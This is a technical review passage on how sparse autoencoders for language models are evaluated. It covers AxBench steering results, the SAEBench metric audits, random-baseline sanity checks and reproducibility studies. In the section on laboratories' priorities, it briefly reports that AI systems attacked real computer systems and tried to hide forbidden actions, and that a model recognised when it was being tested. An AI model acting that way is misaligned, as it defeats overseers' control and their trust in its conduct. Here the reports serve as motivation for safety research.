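*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detecting a concept and on steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. To steer with an SAE, the researchers added a multiple of one latent's direction to the activations while the model wrote its answer.

They drew 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were descriptions of Gemma Scope latents from the website Neuronpedia, where a language model had written them. For each concept, another language model wrote training examples, 144 in all with the negative ones, at a cost of under a cent. For steering, a judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), followed the user's instruction ($I$) and read as fluent text ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean:

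$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The table shows averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | .929 | .894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | .615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | .938 | .543 |
| Difference in means | .942 | .239 |
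| SAE, latent with the matching description | .695 | .165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | .917 | .157 |
| Linear probe | .940 | .098 |
| Word counts | .914 | – |

Prompting steers a model by telling it to include the concept, and detects the concept by asking a judge model whether it is present. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

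An average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers scored 0, because any score above 0 is at least 1. Difference in means did somewhat better, but at least 76% of its answers also scored 0. Concept by concept, it beat the SAE in 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half, whereas prompting beat the SAE in 94%. The SAE steered better than a linear probe, even though the probe was among the best methods for detection, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept can evidently be bad for producing it.

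The detection results depend heavily on the latents' descriptions. When Wu and colleagues chose latents using labelled examples instead of descriptions, the SAE's AUC rose from .695 to .917. That is still below the ordinary probe and about level with word counts, which use no language model. They acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect the automatic descriptions, which often mention particular words and miss broader ideas. If a latent's description is wrong, the test penalises the SAE for failing to produce a concept the latent never represented. AxBench is therefore a fair test of choosing latents by their published descriptions, but a less fair test of the latents themselves. Bad descriptions can't explain all of the poor results, though, because choosing latents with labels did not improve steering.

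These studies are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies, and all three studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope, which the DeepMind team released in 2024, before Matryoshka SAEs existed. But Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their main experiments with another group's SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Do interpretable SAEs steer better?

The closest SAE counterpart to the word-vector studies is *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (ICLR 2026). The researchers trained 90 SAEs, using five designs at six sparsity levels on each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). They scored each SAE with SAEBench's automated interpretability metric, then steered the model with 100 of the SAE's latents and scored the answers as in AxBench.

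They measured agreement between the two scores with Kendall's tau, which compares the SAEs two at a time. If $C$ is the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Across the 4,005 pairs, Kendall's tau was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of them. The 95% range for tau was 0.16 to 0.42, so the relationship is real but weak. Spearman's rho is usually larger on the same data, and would probably be a little above 0.4 here.

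Many latents barely affect the output, so the researchers next looked for those that do. They amplified each latent and measured how much the probability $p$ of the model's most likely next token changed, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Delta=\log p_{\text{before}}-\log p_{\text{after}}$$

If amplifying a latent raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8, $\Delta$ is −0.47. Steering only with latents that had a large change in either direction raised the average score from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 on Qwen and from 0.14 to 0.29 on Gemma-2-9B. An earlier method by Dana Arad and colleagues, which checks whether amplifying a latent promotes the words associated with it, gave 0.23, 0.29 and 0.26. After the selection, most of the agreement with interpretability disappeared:

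| SAEs compared | Number | Tau, all latents | Tau, selected latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | .30 | .08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | .22 | −.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | .46 | .19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | .31 | .03 |
| L0 of about 50 | 15 | .54 | .25 |
| L0 of about 520 | 15 | −.22 | −.18 |

As with word vectors, the result depends on which items one compares. Interpretability was a moderately good guide among the sparsest SAEs and no guide among dense ones. (Each of these groups mixes SAEs for three models, so some of the agreement may come from differences between the models.)

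The researchers' results show that an SAE's average interpretability score is a poor basis for choosing an SAE to steer with. They also conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively, but their data don't quite support this. They compared the steering score of the selected latents with the average interpretability of the whole SAE, and the selected latents might be more or less interpretable than that average. They also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. Because the scores are noisy, the best score partly reflects luck, which could by itself weaken the correlation between interpretability and steering.

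Smith and colleagues point out a flaw in such averages that may contribute. An SAE could have 15,000 latents that each respond to one rare pair of words, and another 1,000 that are always active, do most of the reconstruction and can't be interpreted. Its average interpretability would be excellent, even though nearly all the latents active on a typical token would be meaningless. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active.

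### Choosing better latents

The gains from selection suggest that AxBench underestimated SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that it did. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange sites, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag each post by topic. They measured how well each latent's activity in a post predicted each tag, then kept the best matches and used the tags as the latents' new labels.

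At several of the sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored roughly 0.6, about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where SAEs scored less than 0.2. The method also worked on a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen hadn't used to tune it. When they steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were about as low as those Wu and colleagues had reported, so the improvement probably didn't come from a more lenient test.

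But they did not run LoRA on the new concepts. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's randomly selected descriptions, many of them awkward, while the SAE's score comes from simple tags such as "baseball" for which a good latent exists. Prompting also improved with the new labels, and LoRA might have too. Prompting still scored higher than the SAEs overall, although the two were close on how well the answers included the concept.

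These studies also selected latents in two different ways. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and used labels to look for the best latent for it, which did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen, like the ICLR study, started with the whole dictionary and kept the latents that looked promising. Their latents steered better than random ones even under the old Neuronpedia descriptions, so the choice of latents mattered as well as the descriptions. This is good evidence that some latents control the concepts they appear to represent, but it is less useful for steering towards a particular concept, because the dictionary may have no good latent for it.

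Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting is hardly a fair comparison, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants an answer about baseball, but a researcher who steers with a latent to check what it does learns something that a prompt can't show. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it mainly useful for research.

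They found that dense and sparse SAEs steered about equally well, which also disagrees with the ICLR study's finding on sparsity. They compared existing Gemma Scope SAEs after careful selection, whereas the ICLR researchers trained their own, so both findings may be right.

### Newer designs and missing labels

Another possibility is that the tests used outdated SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs from SAEBench's collection, from the original ReLU SAE of 2023 to Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better on the 113 datasets, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* therefore warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. However, the comparison covered only SAEs with about 16,000 latents, and in SAEBench the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs was clearest at 65,000. The ICLR study did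 not include Matryoshka SAEs. It is still unclear whether a wide Matryoshka SAE would close the gap to ordinary probes.

A more basic objection is that these tasks favour methods trained on labels, because they come with labelled examples and logistic regression is very good at using them. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of the model's true features might improve on ordinary probes only a little. Smith and colleagues likewise became unsure whether a perfect SAE should beat a probe at detecting harmful intent, which may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Losing to a probe is therefore weak evidence about whether an SAE has found the features that the model uses, though it is strong evidence about which tool to use for classifying text.

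If the objection is right, SAEs should do better relative to simpler methods as labels become scarce, but Kantamneni and colleagues saw no such gain on average. At least one result does fit the objection. In a 2024 experiment that they cite, Adam Karvonen and others suppressed SAE latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text), and this worked better than the baselines when little labelled data was available. Smith and colleagues consider the task somewhat niche, because a regular expression is the sort of simple concept that an SAE easily learns a latent for. Probes also need labels to train on, and there are none when nobody yet knows which concept to look for.

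### How laboratories responded

After the harmful-intent experiment, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They did so because several groups had looked for tasks on which SAEs beat good baselines and had found few. They wrote that their own results would not have been enough to persuade them, and that a single failure is not strong evidence when nobody knows which tasks suit SAEs. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs.

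The team kept SAEs for exploring datasets and unexplained behaviour. It advised others to spend less effort on the sparsity-reconstruction trade-off and more on known faults such as absorption, and saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example of such work. It also expected ordinary probes to be immediately useful for monitoring unsafe behaviour with little compute.

By December 2025, the team had extended the change to its whole programme. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and their colleagues reported that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems, using experiments to check their progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) recommends proxy tasks with a clear connection to a safety goal. One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could recognise when it was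 being tested, where simple steering proved more effective than complex methods. Such tasks are extrinsic tests, but they are substitutes for the goal, so a method could do well on them without making a deployed system safer.

Anthropic, whose researchers had done much to popularise SAEs, announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team had mainly tried to explain fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what models are thinking.

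Lindsey's reasons would hold even if SAEs had beaten every baseline. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know the reasoning behind those actions. Classifying headlines or steering a model towards baseball tests only indirectly whether a method can reveal such reasoning.

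## Audits of the SAE benchmarks in 2026

SAEBench has become the standard test of whether a new SAE is better than the last one, for researchers who still want to improve them. In May 2026, Chanin, one of SAEBench's 15 authors, published an audit of whether its scores are good enough for this purpose. The audit covers SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and two forms of sparse probing. These are SAEBench's original form, which uses five datasets, and sae-probes, which uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. The audit leaves out absorption, which looks for one particular fault, and unlearning, which requires a chat model.

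### Scoring the same SAE five times

Many steps in these metrics are random, such as the choice of latents for the automated interpretability test. Chanin ran each metric five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any difference between a metric's five scores is noise.

Suppose a researcher scores two SAEs once each, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the scores then has a variance of $2\sigma^2$, and so a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If $\sigma$ were known exactly, a difference would have to exceed $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\approx 2.77\,\sigma$ to be significant at the usual 5% level. But Chanin had only an estimate, $s$, from five runs. To allow for that, the 1.96 becomes 2.78, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

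$$|\Delta|^{*}=2.78\,\sqrt{2}\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

The results for some of the metrics were:

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | .800 | .002 | .008 |
| RAVEL | .706 | .001 | .004 |
| Automated interpretability | .839 | .004 | .016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | .722 | .009 | .035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | .174 | .008 | .031 |
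| SCR, 500 latents deleted | .351 | .022 | .086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | .094 | .021 | .083 |

A lead of one point on sae-probes is therefore probably real. On TPP with 50 latents deleted, another SAE would have to score 0.177, nearly double the mean, for a single run of each to be enough to conclude that it was better. Chanin repeated most of the tests on three other SAEs, and one for GPT-2 small had even noisier results. Its SCR score with 500 latents deleted had a mean of 0.222 and a standard deviation of 0.060, so the smallest reliable difference was about 0.24, and even an SAE that scored zero would not have been reliably worse.

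These thresholds are rules of thumb, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. They also cover only the randomness that a seed controls. The average interpretability score varies little between runs because it covers 1,000 latents, but van der Ben and colleagues found that it also depends on the choice of texts. The threshold of 0.016 therefore applies only when the same judge scores both SAEs on the same texts.

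### Scores that fall during training

Nobody knows for certain which of two real SAEs is better, but an SAE should generally improve as it trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 50 or 100 active latents each, and evaluated them at 28 checkpoints over 1.5 billion training tokens.

Reconstruction, both forms of sparse probing, automated interpretability and the overall RAVEL score improved with training. SCR and TPP got worse for all four SAEs when the tests deleted 500 latents. TPP rose during training when the test deleted 10 latents or fewer, and fell when it deleted 50 or more. Even with 10 latents deleted, which Chanin treats as the usual setting, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

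SAEs may get worse in some respects as they train, so a falling score does not prove that a metric is bad. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million. Concept splitting, however, explains the declines in SCR poorly. If longer training splits concepts across more latents, deleting a fixed number of latents removes less of each concept, which should lower SCR. But this effect should be largest when the test deletes few latents, and the declines were most consistent at 50 or more.

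Chanin also compared the spread between the four SAEs' average scores with the jitter in each score between checkpoints. The spread was 14 times the jitter for squared reconstruction error, 5 to 7 times for sae-probes, about 4 times for the original sparse probing with one latent, 1.8 times for automated interpretability and 1.5 times for SCR with 500 latents. These SAEs were deliberately very different, so this was an easy test.

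### Choosing between similar SAEs

Researchers more often compare small changes to one design. To imitate this, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many inner dictionaries the training loss included at each step, from one to four. Each version had three training runs from different random seeds. The variance in a metric's scores then has three sources, namely the version, the training seed and the checkpoint, and the useful part is

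$$\text{share}=\frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}}+V_{\text{seed}}+V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In simulations with nothing but noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 scores that Chanin computed passed that mark. The table includes four of the seven, followed by four that failed:

| Score | Version | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
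| Fraction of latents ever active | .78 | .00 | .22 |
| Squared reconstruction error | .39 | .00 | .61 |
| sae-probes, one latent | .27 | .08 | .65 |
| RAVEL | .25 | .26 | .49 |
| Automated interpretability | .16 | .11 | .72 |
| TPP, 10 latents | .10 | .13 | .77 |
| SCR, 10 latents | .09 | .45 | .46 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | .05 | .71 | .24 |

The other three scores that passed add little. Two are alternative measures of reconstruction, and the third is sae-probes with five latents. On the original sparse probing test, retraining the same version changed the score far more than switching versions did. On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR with 10 latents, a different version won with each of the three seeds. If winners were drawn at random, this would happen on about 13 scores. A researcher who trained each version once and compared them on one of these nine scores would have picked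 a version more or less by luck.

The four versions may be equally good at whatever SCR or TPP measures, in which case no metric should separate them. The experiment therefore shows that most of the metrics can't guide this kind of choice, but not that they miss real differences. Using several metrics together doesn't make up for their noise either, since their rankings of these four SAEs barely agree. Sparse probing with one latent had a correlation of −0.4 with sparse probing with ten, although four SAEs are too few for any single correlation to mean much.

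Reconstruction error was by far the steadiest score, and it ranked the versions in the same order for all three seeds. The version with the fewest inner dictionaries, which makes the least use of the Matryoshka design, always had the lowest error. This is expected, because Matryoshka training gives up some reconstruction accuracy for better latents.

### Activations with known features

A metric can give steady answers and still measure the wrong thing. To check for that, one needs SAEs whose quality is known, so Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the artificial data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The standard version has 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To make one activation, a program decides which features are on, gives each of them a strength $c_i$, and adds up their directions $d_i$ and a constant offset $b$:

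$$x=\sum_i c_i d_i+b$$

About 34 features are on at a time. A few are common and most are rare, as with words in a text. Two thirds of the features form trees in which a feature can be on only if its parent is, just as every golden retriever is also a dog and an animal. Two children of the same parent can't be on together. Features also tend to occur in correlated groups. The SAEs trained on these activations have only 4,096 latents, because a real language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

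An SAE then gets two scores for how well it has recovered the features. One, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares the directions of latents and true features. It pairs them one to one so that the average absolute cosine is as high as possible. Suppose latent A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with features 1 and 2, and latent B has cosines of 0.7 and 0.1 with them. Pairing A with feature 1 and B with feature 2 gives an average of 0.5, while the reverse pairing gives 0.75, so the MCC is 0.75.

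The other score, F1, measures how accurately each latent detects when its closest feature is present. An SAE whose latents match the features' directions but are active too often has a high MCC and a low F1. Chanin used a generous standard, counting a metric as valid if it tracked either score.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task may ask whether one particular feature is on. It may also ask about a combination, because a human concept such as "the letter L" could correspond to separate features for the capital and the small letter. The rank correlations with MCC across the 35 SAEs were as follows. The settings are 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for the other two metrics:

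| Metric | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | .70 | .76 | .49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | .48 | .68 | .87 |
| TPP | −.03 | .46 | .60 |
| TPP, on features too rare for the SAE to learn | .42 | .75 | .71 |
| SCR | .65 | −.15 | −.64 |

Sparse probing scores agree fairly well with the ground truth, but they saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with accuracy above 0.99, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The metric is therefore useful for identifying a poor SAE but less reliable for ranking good ones.

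TPP with 10 latents is unrelated to MCC. With more latents the correlation is fairly high, but it is even higher for features that the SAE has no latents left to represent, so TPP must be affected by something other than how well the SAE has learned its features. TPP with these larger numbers of latents also got worse during training on Gemma-2-2B.

SCR with 10 latents looks reasonable at 0.65, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built, whose latents are exactly the first 4,096 features. When 50 or more latents are deleted, better SAEs tend to get lower SCR scores. The result for 500 latents is worse than it would be on a real SAE, because 500 is an eighth of these small dictionaries but less than 1% of one with 65,000 latents. However, SCR with 500 latents also fell during training on real SAEs with 32,000 latents, so the problem isn't limited to small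 dictionaries.

Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranges from 0.90 to −0.10 depending on how often features are on or how much their strengths vary. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so this variation is much weaker evidence than the perfect SAE's low rank.

### How far the artificial data can be trusted

Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a fixed direction, and activations are sums of these directions. Many researchers think language models work roughly this way, but some features may not be single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and present the benchmark as a minimum standard. An SAE that can't find features that have exactly the form SAEs assume is unlikely to find the features in a real model.

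This argument gives stronger grounds for rejecting a metric than for approving one. If SCR misranks SAEs on such simple data, there is little reason to trust it on real models. Sparse probing's success on the artificial data is less informative, because real models may contain complications that the program leaves out. The artificial data do reproduce some results from real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite poor reconstruction, and SAE probes do worse than ordinary probes. These matches make the data more credible, but they don't test the metrics.

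Automated interpretability and RAVEL can't be checked against known right answers in this setting, because automated interpretability needs text to describe and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers one can change. Both give consistent enough results on repeated runs. The training experiments used only one language model, Gemma-2-2B, and Chanin doesn't assume that the results would be the same on others.

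### SAEs with random parts

Another way to test a metric is to give it an SAE that can't be good. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent was active at the same times as before but added some other latent's direction. Chanin also made a version with random weights and the same L0. These runs used fewer datasets and latents than usual, so the scores are comparable only with one another:

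| SAE | sae-probes | Automated interpretability | SCR, 10 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | .881 | .790 | .208 | .697 |
| Shuffled decoder | .881 | .790 | −.002 | .290 |
| Random weights | .745 | .694 | −.002 | .291 |

The shuffled SAE can no longer reconstruct anything, yet its probing and interpretability scores are unchanged, because these metrics depend only on when latents are active. That is enough for detecting a concept, but steering uses a latent's direction, which these metrics don't measure. SCR, despite its faults, drops to zero for both damaged SAEs, so it can separate working SAEs from broken ones, even if it can't rank the working ones.

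Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used subtler controls. They trained SAEs normally except that one part had to stay random, or nearly so. In one version the latents' directions are random and only the encoder learns. In another the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the last the encoder's weights are random, which largely fixes the texts that activate each latent. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

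| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | .852 | .721 | .849 | .720 |
| Random directions | .570 | .692 | .797 | .554 |
| Directions near a random start | .785 | .659 | .723 | .728 |
| Random encoder | .475 | .638 | .731 | .641 |

The paper's summary states that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each baseline figure is from the best baseline for that metric. No single baseline does well on every metric, since the one with the best probing score is far behind on RAVEL. Across two models, three layers in total and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and they had higher explained variance in all 30.

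The baseline that comes closest overall is also less random than it sounds. It keeps each latent's direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, but the latent can still learn to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with a given feature, but 0.6 is still far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which lets a latent reach only about 0.3 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, while the probing and editing scores fell by just 0.02 and 0.05.

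A probing score of 0.70 or a RAVEL score of 0.72 is poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's features, because an SAE that has missed most of them can get the same score. With about 74,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The experiment doesn't show that trained SAEs find nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluation methods, not SAEs as such.

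They also trained SAEs on their own artificial data, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK SAEs recovered 43%. With so few dimensions, the features overlap far more than in SynthSAEBench, so the low recovery rates may not carry over to real models. The gap between reconstruction and recovery appears in both datasets.

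### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

One can also train the SAE normally but randomise the language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. It scores the latents' descriptions mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models.

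A further control replaced each token's usual vector with fresh random noise in a trained model. Scores fell close to chance, so the test doesn't pass everything.

A random network still responds differently to different tokens. If a latent is active only on the word "Tuesday", the description "the word Tuesday" is accurate, and it deserves its high score. The score just can't show whether the model learned anything. To look for more abstract latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

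$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it tended to stay low, so most of their latents probably responded to one or a few tokens. But entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, and it was also high for the noise control.

Other metrics do separate trained models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found clear gaps on sparse probing and SCR with Pythia-1B, and the earlier tests on chess and Othello also showed them. Those tests use concepts chosen in advance, whereas a description can be about anything the latent responds to. When an SAE gets a high interpretability score, it is therefore worth checking what its latents respond to before concluding that they reveal how the model works.

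### Training the same SAE twice

If SAEs recover the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, first by encoder weights and then by decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

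By this definition, two SAEs with 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training longer increased the overlap, and adding latents reduced it. ReLU SAEs shared more latents than the newer TopK SAEs. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

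The unshared latents were harder to describe on average, but some had very good descriptions. One, with a detection score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

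One-to-one matching can make SAEs look more different than they are, because two sets of latents can span the same subspace even when the individual latents don't match. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that latents that reappeared in other runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that didn't reappear had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they reflected low-dimensional structure that did recur. This makes the missing latents less of a problem for studying a layer as a whole, but it doesn't help much with the usual practice of naming latents one at a time.

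Two SAEs can score similarly on SAEBench while having few latents in common. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of their latents, by a strict definition, with an SAE trained on 500 million, and those trained on 50 million shared 29%. Over the same range, reconstruction and probing scores barely changed, and most other scores varied without a clear trend.

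Overlap scores also need a baseline, because even two random dictionaries will seem somewhat alike when each latent is matched with the best of thousands of candidates. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares each similarity score with its value for random dictionaries. In short training runs, decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random level although reconstruction seemed to have converged. Longer training made the decoder directions more similar, but agreement on when latents are active lagged behind. These runs used little compute, so they don't imply that published SAEs are no more alike than random ones. Paulo and Belrose's cutoff of 0.7 is far above the similarity expected by chance.

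Reproducibility also can't replace the other tests, because a method could arrive at the same wrong features every time.

### Using the benchmark after the audit

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the best of the metrics tested. Its many datasets average out much of the noise, and it sets each probe's penalty strength by cross-validation instead of fixing it in advance. Chanin also suggests giving the other metrics more datasets and better probes, and replacing random samples of latents with a repeatable selection. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* at least removes the written description as a source of error in measuring interpretability.

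SAEBench's best-known result, that Matryoshka SAEs perform best, loses some of its support because SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics behind it. On the SAE that Chanin tested, a difference of about 12% in SCR is reliable when 20 latents are deleted, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the 30% to 40% lead of Matryoshka SAEs on that metric. SynthSAEBench provides better support. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five training seeds at each level of sparsity and found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best. The result therefore probably holds, at least where features form hierarchies like those in the artificial data.

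Not all researchers have followed Chanin's advice. In October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* still reported SCR and TPP alongside the other metrics. It found that TPP hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million training tokens, and took this as a sign that separating classes requires relatively little data. Given the audit, it is at least as likely that TPP poorly measures what the extra data improved.

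## What the word-vector debate does and does not teach about SAEs

Some lessons from the word-vector debate apply to SAEs, but others only seem to, because similar results in the two fields have different causes.

### Four parallels

The best supported parallel is that a score's usefulness depends on the task. Chiu and colleagues found that widening the context window generally raised word vectors' MEN scores but lowered their chunking scores. Similarly, widening an SAE's dictionary improves reconstruction but usually increases absorption. Both patterns probably reflect real trade-offs, between topic and grammar for word vectors and between specific and general latents for SAEs. Better tests therefore probably would not remove them.

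In both fields, scores agree more easily when the representations are very different, but the resemblance is partly superficial. The SAE metrics that Chanin compared had an average rank correlation of 0.44 across very different SAEs and 0.08 across similar ones. For word vectors, the rank correlation between MEN and chunking was 0.89 across the six methods that Wang and colleagues compared in 2019, and −0.98 across the nine window sizes that Chiu and colleagues compared. The −0.98 reflects a strong disagreement with a clear cause, and someone who knew about it could have found the best window for chunking by picking the one with the lowest MEN score. A correlation of 0.08 is too weak to use this way. Much of the disagreement between SAE metrics comes from noise, which more datasets and repeated runs can reduce, whereas adding word pairs to MEN would only have given a more precise measurement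 of the wrong property for chunking.

Simple baselines have beaten the favoured method in both fields. Plain word counts did better than all six sets of vectors on film reviews, and SAEs did worse than logistic regression across 113 datasets and worse than prompting in AxBench. This is more discouraging for SAEs. Word vectors contain information from billions of words of unlabelled text, which a classifier trained on a few hundred labelled sentences lacks, so they should help when labels are scarce, and Qu and colleagues found that they did. An SAE computes its latents from the same activation that an ordinary probe uses, so the latents can't add information. They could still help by organising the activation's information better, but Kantamneni and colleagues saw no such benefit on average, even with very few labels.

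The last parallel is that a suite of tasks becomes the next thing researchers optimise for. The evidence for this is stronger for embeddings, where RTEB's creators reported overfitting to public datasets. Chanin describes a similar risk for SAEs, since researchers justify small design changes by their SAEBench scores and later work builds on whichever variant scored highest. Nobody has yet shown that SAE designs are overfitted to SAEBench.

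Noise is a more immediate problem. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good variants and reports the one with the highest TPP score. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Chanin measured a mean of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021 with 50 latents deleted, so the best variant would score about 0.126. This looks like a one-third improvement, but it would disappear when someone repeated the test.

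### Who corrects the faults

Word vectors are usually fed into a trained system that produces the final result, and that system can correct some of their faults. For example, rotating two dimensions of a set of word vectors by 45 degrees makes no difference to a linear classifier trained on them.

Applying the same rotation to two SAE latents, one for dogs and one for tax law, produces two latents that each respond to both subjects. No short description fits either one, and deleting one to remove the concept of dogs also damages the concept of tax law. Schnabel and colleagues didn't test individual dimensions of word vectors for meaning because they considered those dimensions uninterpretable.

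The finding that intrinsic differences often shrink inside a trained system applies to SAE probes, because they are trained too, but not to reading latents or using them to edit a model.

Word-vector researchers could also check their scores against human ratings. SAE researchers have no such standard outside artificial data and a few special cases, such as board games. Chanin accepts that even a metric that passes every check in the audit might be wrong on real language models.

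However, the human ratings did not fully settle which vectors were better, because the ranking depended on what the judges were asked to do. When people chose the neighbour most similar to a word, TSCCA vectors did significantly worse than CBOW vectors. Schnabel and colleagues also gave people a word, two of its nearest neighbours and an intruder, and asked them to find the intruder. On this test, TSCCA vectors did about as well as CBOW vectors.

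### When being understandable is the goal

People train SAEs partly to read their latents, whereas someone who trains a tagger does not need to understand its word vectors. An accurate description of a latent is therefore part of the goal of training an SAE, and an intrinsic score can measure that part.

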